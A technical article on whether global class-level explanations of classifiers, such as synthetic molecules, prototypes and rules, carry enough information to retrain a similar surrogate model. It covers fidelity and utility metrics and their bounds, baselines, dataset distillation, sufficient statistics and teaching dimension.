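# Whether explanations of a classifier contain enough information to retrain a similar one

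## Global explanations, retraining and how success is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into animal species or molecules into harmful and harmless ones. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in a very large number of numerical weights. Nobody can tell by reading those weights what the network has learned about a class. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence therefore build summaries of trained classifiers that a person can inspect, but it is hard to judge whether a given summary is any good.

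One way to check whether an explanation captures what a classifier learned is to train a new network on the explanation alone and see if it behaves like the original. Nian, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Globally Interpretable Graph Learning via Distribution Matching*, using MUTAG, a collection of 188 chemical compounds, and other datasets. On MUTAG, the original network predicts whether a compound causes mutations in a bacterium. Its explanation consists of ten small synthetic molecules for each of the two classes, which are presented as the patterns the network relies on. The new network is trained on these twenty molecules and none of the original data. Nian, Chang and colleagues reason that if the explanation contains the patterns the original network learned, the new network should be similar. They also suggest that a developer could publish such an explanation with a model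 to show what it learned without releasing the training data.

The classifier being explained is the *target model*, the new one is the *surrogate model*, and the experiment is a *retraining test*. If the test fails, either the summary lacks something or the surrogate could not use what was there. Passing shows that the summary contained enough information for a learner, but not whether a person could have extracted the same information.

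### Local and global explanations

Most explanation methods are local, meaning they explain one prediction. A global explanation describes how the target model treats an entire class or the entire range of inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) illustrates the difference with a loan model that uses an applicant's age, income and debt-to-income ratio. The model rejects an applicant with small debts whose income is below its threshold. Income alone is a good local explanation of this rejection, because the model would very probably reject anyone else with that income. It may still be a poor explanation of the whole model, because the outcome for other applicants can depend on income and debt together.

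Koriche and Bounia make the distinction exact for explanations that consist of a small set of features $K$. Let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ the input whose label needs explaining. The local relevance of $K$ is the probability that a random input $z$ receives the same label as $x$, given that $z$ agrees with $x$ on every feature in $K$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid z_K = x_K)}\left[f(x) = f(z)\right]$$

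The global relevance of $K$ is the average of this quantity when $x$, too, is a random draw from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs.

By this definition, an explanation can be perfect without containing enough information to rebuild the model. Suppose that income and debt ratio together have a global relevance of 1, so that they always determine the outcome. A learner cannot rebuild the model from this explanation, because it does not include a single decision. A second model that reversed every decision of $f$ would give the same pair of features the same score. Koriche and Bounia themselves distinguish surrogate models, which are meant to recover the classifier, from their global explanations, which are meant to find the features that determine its predictions.

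### Forms of class-level summary

Most retraining tests concern *class-level summaries*, which are global explanations of individual classes. One form of summary is a *typical input*, such as the synthetic molecules. For the mutagenic class, Nian and colleagues' method produced small graphs of atoms (nodes) and chemical bonds (edges) that contain nitro groups and carbon rings.

*Prototypes* serve the same purpose using pieces of real data. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) represent each class of an image classifier, such as "basketball", by six small crops. They collect up to 60 images that the model assigns to the class and weight the network's internal activations for those images by how much they contributed to the prediction. They then split the result into six components and pick the crop from the dataset that lies closest to each.

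Other summaries start from a *feature attribution*, a local explanation that scores each part of an input for its effect on the prediction. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) built *Attri-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier that first computes, for each medical finding, a map of the changes to every pixel that would remove the signs of that finding. The learned average of these maps for one finding, such as an enlarged heart, is an *aggregated attribution*, which they call a class center. By viewing the class centers together with the weights of the final classification step, they could spot shortcuts that they had planted in the training images.

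*Concept scores* are further removed from any actual input. TCAV (2018) measures how much a human-chosen concept matters to a class, such as how much stripes matter to "zebra". Explanations can also take the form of *rules*. *Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) explains a detector of network attacks by taking every training record that the model assigns to a class, extracting the minimal set of features responsible for each decision, and pooling the results. It then computes an interval of typical values for each important feature, so the summary of "attack" is a list of features with lower and upper limits.

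A learner needs labeled inputs. Typical inputs already have that form, and so do prototypes, apart from some resizing or stitching. The other forms of explanation need conversion, which can lose or add information. To train on interval rules, one would have to draw values from each interval and label the resulting records with the class. Values for the features without an interval must come from somewhere else, and if the sampler draws each feature separately, any pattern that involves two features at once is lost. A score for stripes contains no pictures of stripes, so someone has to find some, and those pictures add information that the score didn't contain. An average attribution map shows where evidence tends to lie, but not what an input should contain there.

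Nian and colleagues met this problem when they compared their graphs with other kinds of explanation. For a logistic regression, they turned the edges with the largest weights into training graphs. For GLGExplainer, which outputs logical formulas over learned concepts, they represented each concept by the local explanations that matched it best and generated two graphs per concept. The surrogate trained only on these graphs, not on the logic that joined the concepts. Such a test scores the explanation together with its conversion into training data, so a bad result may come from either. Transparent surrogates, such as a small decision tree fitted to the target model's outputs, avoid this problem because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out, a user can reason with them directly in place of the original.

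### Predictive accuracy, model fidelity and model utility

Three measures recur in this literature. Nian and colleagues define all three formally in the paper that introduced the graph distribution matching method and model fidelity in the sense used here. Let $f$ be the target model, $g$ the surrogate, $S_c$ the summary of class $c$, and $C$ the number of classes. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be test inputs with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The function $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

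*Predictive accuracy* is the share of class-level summaries that the target model assigns to the intended class:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbb{1}\left(f(S_c)=c\right)$$

No retraining takes place here. With several summaries per class, the average runs over all of them.

*Model fidelity* is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the target model choose the same class, whether or not that class is correct:

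$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(g(x_i)=f(x_i)\right)$$

*Model utility* is the surrogate's ordinary accuracy against the true labels:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(g(x_i)=y_i\right)$$

Fidelity here always means the share of inputs for which the two models choose the same class. In *ExplainReduce* (2025) it is instead a loss, the average distance between the two models' outputs, so lower values are better. Nian and colleagues use the word both for the share of matching choices and for the cosine similarity between the probabilities that the two models assign to the classes. These two measures can differ sharply. If one model gives a pair of classes 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the cosine is above 0.999 although the models choose different classes. If one gives 99% and 1% and the other 51% and 49%, the cosine is only about 0.73 although they choose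 the same class.

High predictive accuracy guarantees very little about the other two measures. For example, a target model might tell zebras from horses by adding up points. Stripes add 20 points and a plain coat subtracts 20, while a savannah background adds 5 and a paddock subtracts 5. A positive total means zebra, and the standard logistic function turns the total into a probability. Suppose the summary of "zebra" is a patch of savannah and the summary of "horse" is a patch of paddock, with no coat visible in either. The target model assigns both to the intended class with 99.3% probability, so predictive accuracy is perfect. A search for inputs that the target model assigns to "zebra" with high probability could reasonably stop at the savannah patch.

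A surrogate trained on the two patches can use only the background to tell the animals apart. Suppose the test set has 50 zebras and 50 horses, with ten of the zebras in zoo paddocks and five of the horses on the savannah. The target model classifies all 100 correctly because the coat always outweighs the background. The surrogate gets 15 wrong, so fidelity and utility are both 85%. If half the animals of each species stood in front of the "wrong" background, both figures would drop to 50%, the same as guessing. The summary included a cue that the target model uses, but left out the coat, which the model mainly relies on to separate the two classes.

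Real summaries have similar gaps. Herdt and Otero Baguer report that their prototypes for Alaskan Malamute and Siberian Husky look almost identical. The problem is already visible in the target model's own output. Given the malamute crops joined into one image, the model assigned 37% to Eskimo Dog, 16% to Siberian Husky and only 14% to Alaskan Malamute. When they extracted new prototypes to contrast malamutes with huskies, the malamute figure rose to 50%.

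Their overall results are much better than that. A standard image network, ResNet50, assigned the joined crops to the intended class for 94.1% of 1,000 classes. They then repeated the test with crops taken only from images that the network had assigned to other classes, and it still chose the intended class for 71.0%. The crops in one "basketball" strip came from images that the network had labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. A surrogate trained on that strip would learn "basketball" from fragments of images that the target model assigns to other classes, and it is far from obvious that it would learn the same concept.

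Nian and colleagues tested their own implementation of GNNInterpreter, an earlier method that generates graphs which a trained network assigns to a chosen class. On BA-Motif, a synthetic dataset with two equally large classes, the target model assigned every generated graph to its intended class. Surrogates trained on ten of these graphs per class agreed with the target model on 79.01% of test graphs, whereas always predicting the same class would give 50%. The generated graphs therefore contained some information useful for retraining, but much less than their perfect predictive accuracy would suggest.

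### How agreement and accuracy constrain each other

Fidelity and utility constrain each other. Let $a$ be the target model's accuracy on a test set, $b$ the surrogate's accuracy on the same set (its utility), and $F$ the agreement between the two models' predictions (the fidelity).

The lower bound on $F$ comes from the inputs that both models classify correctly. The target model is wrong on a share $1-a$ of the inputs and the surrogate on a share $1-b$, so at least one of them is wrong on a share of at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$. On the rest, both models give the true label and therefore agree, so $F \geq a+b-1$.

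For the upper bound, suppose that the target model is the more accurate one. It is right on a share $a$ of the inputs, and the surrogate can be right on at most $b$ of them. On at least $a-b$ of the inputs, then, the target model gives the true label while the surrogate gives a false one, and there they must disagree. The same argument works with the roles exchanged, which gives

$$a+b-1 \;\leq\; F \;\leq\; 1-|a-b|$$

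*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, states the same limits in terms of disagreement and error rates.

On 200 test inputs in two classes, a target model with 90% accuracy makes 20 errors and a surrogate with 80% accuracy makes 40. How often the two models agree depends on how many inputs they both get wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | Fidelity |
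|---|---|---|---|
| No input defeats both models | 140 | 0 | 70% |
| Errors are independent | 144 | 4 | 74% |
| The surrogate repeats every error of the target model | 160 | 20 | 90% |

With these accuracies, two models with independent errors would reach a fidelity of 74%, and no surrogate could exceed 90%. With more than two classes, both models may be wrong but choose different classes, so independent errors would give somewhat less than 74%.

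The case $a=1$, where the target model never errs, is common with synthetic datasets. Both bounds then equal $b$, so fidelity and utility are the same number, and the test cannot distinguish a surrogate that copied the target model from one that learned the task. Distinguishing them requires inputs on which the target model is wrong.

The identity is also useful for checking published results. Nian and colleagues report 100% accuracy for their target model on BA-Motif. For surrogates trained on ten of their own graphs per class, they report a fidelity of 91.60% and a utility of 98.00%. If all three figures came from the same test set and the same models, fidelity and utility would have to be equal. The figures must come from different test sets or different models, or contain an error, so it would be unwise to interpret the gap between fidelity and utility.

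One can also correct agreement for what accuracy alone would produce, as Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) did in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image networks with human observers. Two independent observers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ are both right or both wrong on a share $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$ of the inputs. Geirhos and colleagues subtract this from the observed share and divide by the largest possible excess, which gives a score $\kappa$ that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In the example above, a measured fidelity of 84% would mean $\kappa = (0.84-0.74)/(1-0.74) \approx 0.38$. The correction matters most when both models are good. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time overlap on 90.5% of the inputs, so a fidelity of 90% between two such models in a two-class task would be no evidence of copying.

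Even a high $\kappa$ does not prove that two models work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues note that quicksort and mergesort always give the same output, although they sort a list by different procedures. They also found that image networks make remarkably consistent errors, whatever their architecture. A surrogate may therefore share errors with the target model because both are neural networks doing the same task, even if the explanation contributed nothing. A second network trained in the ordinary way on the full data would give a reference value for how much resemblance to expect.

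### Baselines and controls

The most informative baseline is a surrogate trained on the same number of real examples, chosen at random. If ten random molecules per class work as well as ten that are supposed to capture what the network learned, there is no evidence that the explanation carries more information than a random sample. Nian and colleagues include such a baseline, but its importance is clearest in the related field of *dataset distillation*, where researchers try to build a very small synthetic training set on which a model learns nearly as well as on the full one.

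*DD-Ranking* (2025), a benchmark for distillation methods, scores each method by how much more accurate a model is when trained on the method's synthetic images than when trained on the same number of random real ones, with the rest of the training unchanged. With ten synthetic images per class on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, the method MTT beats random images by 30.9 percentage points, while SRe2L does 5.7 points worse than random images. The benchmark also reports the gap to training on the full dataset, which is 23.7 points for MTT.

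When random examples are compared with an explanation, their labels need to come from the same source as the explanation's. Many distillation methods use soft labels, which are the full list of class probabilities from an already trained network and so carry a good deal of that network's knowledge by themselves. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024) found that random training images with soft labels perform about as well as distilled ones. For one family of methods, *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) found that random images did better than distilled ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNette and ImageNet-1K, but worse on TinyImageNet and ImageWoof. In the DD-Ranking experiments, even random noise with soft labels trained a classifier that did substantially better than guessing. If the target model supplies soft labels for its own explanation, a successful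 retraining test may therefore have little to do with the explanation.

Augmentation, which crops and distorts training images to produce more varied examples, can also inflate results. In the benchmark's tests, the accuracy of RDED, another distillation method, on ImageNet-1K with ten images per class fell from 42.0% to 15.3% without augmentation.

The majority-class rate is a simpler baseline that is easy to forget. A surrogate that always predicts the most common class has a utility equal to that class's share of the test set. The equivalent baseline for fidelity is the share of test records that the *target model* assigns to the class it predicts most often. Jemaa and colleagues' attack detector classified 5,795 of 8,853 test records as normal traffic, so a surrogate that always predicted "normal" would reach a fidelity of 65% without learning anything. On a dataset with four equal classes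 and an accurate target model, the baseline is about 25%. A fidelity of 70% would therefore be respectable on the four-class dataset but nearly worthless for the attack detector.

Small test sets also add noise. Nian and colleagues hold back 15% of each dataset for testing. For MUTAG this is about 28 compounds, so each compound changes fidelity by 3.5 points. They repeat each evaluation five times and report the spread.

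Finally, the surrogate needs different random starting weights from the target model, or better still a different architecture. Two networks with the same starting weights are identical before training. In one of Nian and colleagues' experiments, the target model and the surrogate share their starting weights, so fidelity begins at 1 and declines during training. Some of the agreement at the end may be due to those shared weights.

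Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a more extreme effect. They train a teacher network on handwritten digits, then train a student on random noise to match extra outputs of the teacher that are unrelated to digits. Although the student receives no digit images or labels, it learns to recognise digits well above chance. Li and colleagues call shared starting weights a strict prerequisite for this effect, so starting the student from new random weights prevents it. Their student matches numerical outputs, which carry more information than class labels, so the danger for retraining tests is greatest where the target model's probabilities serve as labels. Changing the architecture also guards against summaries that suit only one network design. *DD-Ranking* repeats its evaluations with five random seeds and adds several other designs, including AlexNet, VGG-11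 and two kinds of vision transformer.

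## When a class summary is enough in theory

A surrogate trained on a class summary can match one trained on the full data only if the summary contains everything the training procedure would extract from that data. For some simpler learners, the formula for the trained model shows which quantities these are, but nobody can list them for a deep network.

### Summaries that lose nothing

A statistic is any quantity computed from a dataset, such as an average or a count. It is *sufficient* for a learner if the learner needs nothing else from the data. If $A(D)$ is the model that learner $A$ produces from data $D$, then a statistic $T$ is sufficient when some function $h$ gives

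$$A(D) = h(T(D))$$

for every dataset $D$. (Statisticians usually define sufficiency for a family of probability distributions: once $T$ is known, the rest of the data carries no further information about which member of the family produced it. A learner that fits such a family by maximum likelihood then needs only $T$.)

*Naive Bayes* is a learner that treats the features of an input as independent of each other within each class. Take a spam filter whose features record whether each of $d$ words occurs in a message. Suppose that $n_c$ of the $n$ training messages belong to class $c$, and that $n_{cj}$ of those contain word $j$. The learner estimates the class frequency $\pi_c = n_c/n$ and the word frequencies $p_{cj} = n_{cj}/n_c$. It then assigns a new message, with $x_j = 1$ if word $j$ occurs and $x_j = 0$ otherwise, to the class with the largest value of

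$$\pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{d} p_{cj}^{\,x_j}(1-p_{cj})^{1-x_j}$$

The classifier uses only the class frequencies and the per-class word frequencies. With 10,000 words and two classes, 20,001 numbers can replace an archive of any size, and a person can read each one as a plain fact, such as how common a word is in spam. Most implementations also add a small constant to every count so that a word that never occurred in a class doesn't get a probability of zero. These implementations need the raw counts as well as the frequencies.

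*Linear discriminant analysis* assumes that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Each class has its own mean $\mu_c$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of every feature and the extent to which each pair of features varies together. The learner assigns an input $x$ to the class with the highest score

$$\delta_c(x) = x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c$$

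so the class means, the shared covariance and the class frequencies are sufficient. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the ten means take up 7,840 numbers and the covariance matrix another 307,720. The average image of each digit would be a natural class-level summary to show to a user, but it would leave out more than 97% of what this learner needs.

Sufficiency guarantees only that a surrogate trained on the summary matches one trained on the full data. If the target model is a naive Bayes classifier, a surrogate trained on the summary of its training data will match it exactly. If the target model is a deep network, and the summary gives word frequencies for the messages that the network labels as spam, a naive Bayes surrogate will be the same as if it had trained on all those messages, but it may still be a poor copy of the network.

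### Two summaries that leave out the rule

Suppose two features independently take the values $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, and the class is their product. The positive class then consists of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the negative class of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. In both classes, each feature equals $+1$ half the time, so its mean is 0. A summary of class means, or of how often each feature takes each value, is therefore identical for the two classes.

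A learner can only guess from this summary, because swapping the two labels would leave the summary unchanged. If a classifier built from it is right on a share $a$ of the inputs under one labelling, it is right on a share $1-a$ under the other, so its accuracy averages 50% over the two labellings.

Using the summary doesn't hurt naive Bayes here, because it could only guess even with the full data. A learner that searches all two-level decision trees would classify every input correctly with the full data, but can only guess from the summary. Linear discriminant analysis fails even with its larger summary, because the covariance of the two features is $+1$ in the positive class and $-1$ in the negative class, so the pooled covariance is 0. Keeping a separate covariance matrix for each class would solve this case. But if the class is the product of three features, every pair of them is independent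 within each class, so only a table of all three features together shows the rule.

Four labelled examples, one for each combination of the two features, contain the whole rule. Typical inputs can therefore be enough to retrain a similar classifier even when averages over the same inputs are not.

Most losses are less total. In a second example, two equally common Gaussian classes have means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Within each class both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

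$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting the discriminant score of the negative class from that of the positive class leaves $\frac{2}{0.36}(x_1 - 0.8x_2)$, because the other terms cancel. The full rule is therefore to choose the positive class when $s = x_1 - 0.8x_2$ is above zero. In the positive class, $s$ has mean 1 and variance

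$$1 + 0.8^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$$

so its standard deviation is 0.6. Zero lies $1/0.6 \approx 1.667$ standard deviations below the mean, and a Gaussian variable exceeds that point with probability $\Phi(1.667) \approx 0.952$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The negative class is the mirror image, so the full rule is right 95.2% of the time.

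A learner that has only the class means can do no better than assign each point to the class with the nearer mean, which means checking whether $x_1$ is above zero. In the positive class $x_1$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so this rule is right with probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.841$. If the full rule is the target model, the surrogate built from the means has a utility of 84.1% and, by numerical integration, a fidelity of about 85.2%.

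The second feature has the same mean in both classes, so the summary doesn't show that it can be used to correct the first. When $x_2$ is high, $x_1$ is probably high as well for reasons unrelated to the class, and subtracting $0.8x_2$ from $x_1$ removes 64% of that noise. Adding each feature's variance to the summary wouldn't help, but adding the correlation, a single number, would restore the full 95.2% accuracy.

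### One designed example

The summaries above describe existing data. A summary can also consist of inputs designed for training, and very few of these may be enough.

*Ridge regression* looks for a weight vector $w$ such that the product $x \cdot w$ predicts a number $y$, and it uses a penalty $\lambda > 0$ to keep the weights small. The sign of $x \cdot w$ can serve as a two-class classifier. With a single training example $(x, y)$, the learner minimises

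$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x\cdot w - y)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $(x\cdot w - y)\,x + \lambda w = 0$. This means that $w$ is a multiple of $x$. Substituting $w = cx$ gives $c = y/(|x|^2+\lambda)$, and therefore

$$w = \frac{x\,y}{|x|^2 + \lambda}$$

Suppose we want the learner to return a nonzero weight vector $w^*$. Choosing $x = w^*$ and $y = |w^*|^2 + \lambda$ cancels the denominator, so the learner returns exactly $w^*$. For $w^* = (3,4)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the squared length is 25, so $y = 26$ and the learner returns $(3,4) \times 26/26 = (3,4)$.

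The designer has written the weights in the format of a training example. The example has three numbers, one more than the weight vector, so it does not compress the weights.

### How many examples a teacher needs

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, prove a slightly more general form of this construction, where $x$ may be any nonzero multiple of $w^*$ as long as $y$ changes to match. For instance, the input $(0.3, 0.4)$ with the label 12.5 also produces $(3,4)$. They use the construction to calculate a *teaching dimension*, the size of the smallest training set from which a given learner produces exactly a given model. They imagine a teacher who knows the learner and the desired model and may invent any inputs.

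Their introductory example is a classifier that sorts the integers from 1 to 10 by a threshold. Two examples, 8 labeled negative and 9 labeled positive, are enough to teach a threshold of 9. If the threshold can be any real number, whether a finite set of examples is enough depends on the learner. A learner that merely keeps every threshold consistent with its examples will always have more than one left. A support vector machine (SVM), which puts the boundary midway between the closest examples of opposite classes, can learn the threshold from two examples.

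Liu and Zhu obtain the following numbers for linear learners with no constant offset, assuming a positive penalty $\lambda$ and nonzero target weights. The third column applies their formulas to $w^* = (3,4)$ and $\lambda = 1$.

| Learner | Examples for the exact weights | For $w^* = (3,4)$, $\lambda = 1$ | Examples for the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | not applicable |
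| SVM | $\lambda\lvert w^*\rvert^2$, rounded up | 25 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | $\lambda\lvert w^*\rvert^2/0.2785$, rounded up | 90 | 1 |

The large differences come from the labels. Ridge regression accepts a label of any size, so a single example can pull on the weights as hard as necessary. The SVM and logistic regression accept only $+1$ and $-1$. At the SVM's solution, the examples' pull must balance the penalty's, which has strength $\lambda|w^*|^2 = 25$ when measured along $w^*$. Each example contributes at most 1, because it stops pulling on the weights once $y\,(x\cdot w)$ exceeds 1. The SVM therefore needs at least 25 examples, and 25 copies of the input $(0.12, 0.16)$ with the label $+1$ are enough. For logistic regression, one example can contribute at most the maximum of $t/(1+e^t)$, about 0.2785, so 90 examples are needed.

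Only the last column matters for fidelity to a two-class linear target model, so one designed example would be enough to pass the retraining test, or two if the model has an offset.

### Proofs about distilled datasets

Research on dataset distillation has extended such constructions to many classes and to *kernel ridge regression*, which converts each input $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and fits ridge regression to the features. $\phi$ can be a neural network with fixed weights. *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020) introduced Kernel Inducing Points, a search procedure for this setting with which ten synthetic images could outperform hundreds or thousands of ordinary ones.

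The search is unnecessary in many cases. *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Chen, Huang and Weng, 2024) derives the distilled examples directly from the target model's weights. It starts with ordinary ridge regression, for $k$ classes and at least $k$ input features. In general, fewer than $k$ examples can't recover the weights. With $k$ or more, exact recovery is possible if the labels are linearly independent across the classes and the surrogate's penalty is small enough, so one example per class suffices. For MNIST, that means ten images with 7,840 numbers in total, as many as the target model has weights.

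The single-example formula shows that the penalty limits which models one example can teach. For a label $y$, ridge regression returns a weight vector of length $|x|y/(|x|^2+\lambda)$, which is at most $y/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$ for any input. The target $(3,4)$ has length 5, so no input can teach it unless $\lambda$ is at most $y^2/100$. This allows penalties up to 6.76 for a label of 26, but only up to 0.01 for a label of 1.

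For kernel ridge regression, the same argument gives the *features* that the distilled examples must have. If $\phi$ is surjective, every feature vector belongs to some input, so one example per class is still enough. Fully connected networks meet this condition when their layers never get wider, their weight matrices have full rank and their activation function can produce every real number. Networks whose first layer is wider than the input generally don't. For these networks, Chen and colleagues prove that one example per class is not enough in general, although $k+1$ can be enough if the network is linear and certain matrices have full rank. The minimum for nonlinear networks of this kind is an open problem.

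In their experiments, the recovery worked almost perfectly where the theorem applies. With features from a random one-hidden-layer network, the model classified 93.89% of the MNIST test images correctly, whether it had trained on the original data or on one designed image per class. On CIFAR-10, it scored 47.86% with the original data and 47.87% with the designed images, and they attribute the difference to numerical error. Exact recovery reproduces the original model even when, as on CIFAR-10, that model is inaccurate.

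Exact recovery takes far more examples when the inputs are given and only the labels can be chosen. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary ridge regression then generally needs as many examples as there are input features, which is 784 for MNIST. The images can show anything, as long as they are linearly independent. When the surrogate has no penalty, the right labels are the target model's own output scores, so 784 images of random noise labelled with those scores would rebuild a linear model exactly. This is an extreme case of the problem with soft labels.

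Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets*, study kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, such as the Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many features. They replace these kernels with $s$ random features, where $s$ has to be of the order of $d_\lambda \log d_\lambda$. Here $d_\lambda$ is the *effective number of degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent patterns in the data that the penalty lets the model use. They assume bounded labels, a solution of limited size and a penalty that isn't too large. In the space of random features, $s+1$ distilled examples can then give exactly the same solution as the full data.

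The guarantee is weaker for the original kernel. Some weighted combination of kernel functions centred on the distilled inputs differs from the full solution by a mean squared error of at most $8\lambda$ on the training inputs. But a learner trained on the distilled examples may not find that combination, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a retraining test would succeed.

In all these results the features are fixed and training adjusts only the final weights. A neural network also learns its features, and theory has only begun to cover that case. Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks*, analyse a two-layer network with $L$ hidden units. Its inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian variables, and its target is a polynomial in only $r$ linear combinations of them. Under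 some further conditions on the polynomial, they prove that distilled data of size $r^2d + L$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is enough to train a network that predicts well on new inputs.

Storing the network would take about $Ld$ numbers. With $d = 1{,}000$, $r = 2$ and $L = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the distilled data would need 14,000 numbers and the network 10 million. The distilled data take less space because they only have to encode the few directions that matter. The proof concerns prediction error on a regression task, which is closer to utility than to fidelity.

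Kinoshita and colleagues suspect that real image data behave similarly. They cite estimates of intrinsic dimension of about 13 for MNIST, 19 for the house-number dataset SVHN and 26 for CIFAR-10. The accuracy of networks trained on 500 distilled images falls as this dimension rises, from roughly 98% on MNIST to 82% on SVHN and 54% on CIFAR-10. With only three datasets, though, the effect of intrinsic dimension is hard to separate from everything else that makes CIFAR-10 difficult.

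### The same summary with a different learner

All of these guarantees depend on the learner as well as the summary. The example $(3,4)$ with the label 26 produces the weights $(3,4)$ only if the penalty is 1. With a penalty of 27, the learner returns $(3,4) \times 26/52 = (1.5, 2)$. The classes stay the same in this case because the vector's direction hasn't changed, but any use of the numerical output would suffer.

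A summary that works for every penalty has to be larger. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Zachary Izzo and James Zou that reproducing ridge regression for all penalties at once takes $d$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input features. Sufficient statistics explain this number. If the columns of $X$ are the training inputs and those of $Y$ their labels, the solution for any penalty is

$$W = YX^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

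so the matrices $XX^\top$ and $YX^\top$ are sufficient. One can always construct $d$ examples that give the same two matrices as the full data. Fewer won't do when $XX^\top$ has full rank, because $m$ examples can only produce a matrix of rank $m$. For MNIST-sized images, knowing the penalty in advance reduces the requirement from 784 examples to ten.

The starting weights matter whenever more than one model fits the training data. Without a penalty, every weight vector with $3w_1 + 4w_2 = 26$ fits the single example exactly. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which here is always along $(3,4)$. Starting from zero, it ends at $(3.12, 4.16)$, which gives the same classifier as $(3,4)$. Starting from $(4,-3)$, which is perpendicular to the example, it ends at $(7.12, 1.16)$. This model's boundary is 44 degrees away from that of $(3,4)$,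 and if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the two models disagree on 24% of them. Neural networks generally have many solutions that fit a small training set, so their starting weights can have a similar effect.

The theorems on kernel ridge regression assume that the target model and surrogate share the same features $\phi$, which depend on the architecture. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues with network features, $\phi$ was a network with random weights, so with a new random draw or a different number of layers, $\phi$ would change and the guarantee would no longer hold. Kinoshita and colleagues mention more general work by Luo and Xu (2025), who characterise the error of models trained on distilled data across a set of training algorithms and starting points.

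A surrogate may also be unable to represent the target model. In the product example, a single straight boundary can classify at most three of the four points correctly, so a linear surrogate's fidelity cannot exceed 75%, whatever the summary contains. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies such questions in general. In its setting, an algorithm receives the complete target model $f$ and a sample of unlabelled inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must find a model $g$ in a given class of permitted surrogates that disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, which means a fidelity of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

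This task is easier than learning from a summary, because the algorithm can inspect or query $f$ freely. Suppose a network's output depends on only five of 1,000 binary features. Boix-Adserà points to an existing method that finds those five and their full truth table without any sample, using a number of queries that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Researchers conjecture that learning the same rule from noisy random examples takes on the order of $1{,}000^5$ operations. A summary containing the five features and their truth table would also be enough, but someone with access to the target model would have to produce it.

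The algorithm needs few inputs if the permitted surrogates can match every possible target model to any desired precision. If there are finitely many possible inputs, it needs none, because the target model is itself a permitted surrogate. If the possible inputs are infinite but countable, $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ sampled inputs are enough, which is 60 for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$. Both results ignore computing time.

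Even complete knowledge of the target model may not be enough when the surrogates are too limited to match it and the aim is to find the best of them. Boix-Adserà constructs a case in which the target model always outputs 0, while the possible inputs come in $m$ pairs and every permitted surrogate wrongly outputs 1 on one input from each pair. The best surrogate errs on the rarer input of each pair, but knowing the target model doesn't help identify the rarer inputs. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best surrogate requires at least $m/(20{,}000\,\varepsilon^2)$ sampled inputs, which for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is a quarter of the number of possible inputs. A class-level summary with a few typical inputs per class doesn't record how common different inputs are, so it provides no basis for choosing the weaker surrogate whose errors reduce fidelity least.

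## How class-level graphs are built for graph classifiers

No formula gives a summary that would be enough for a deep network, so explanation methods have to search for one. The search is harder for graphs than for images because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, while a bond between two atoms is either present or absent.

### Graph neural networks

The average MUTAG compound is a graph of about 18 atoms (nodes) and 20 chemical bonds (edges). Two matrices store each graph. The *adjacency matrix* $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. The *feature matrix* $X$ has a row for each node, which in MUTAG shows which of seven elements the atom is. (The dataset leaves out hydrogen.)

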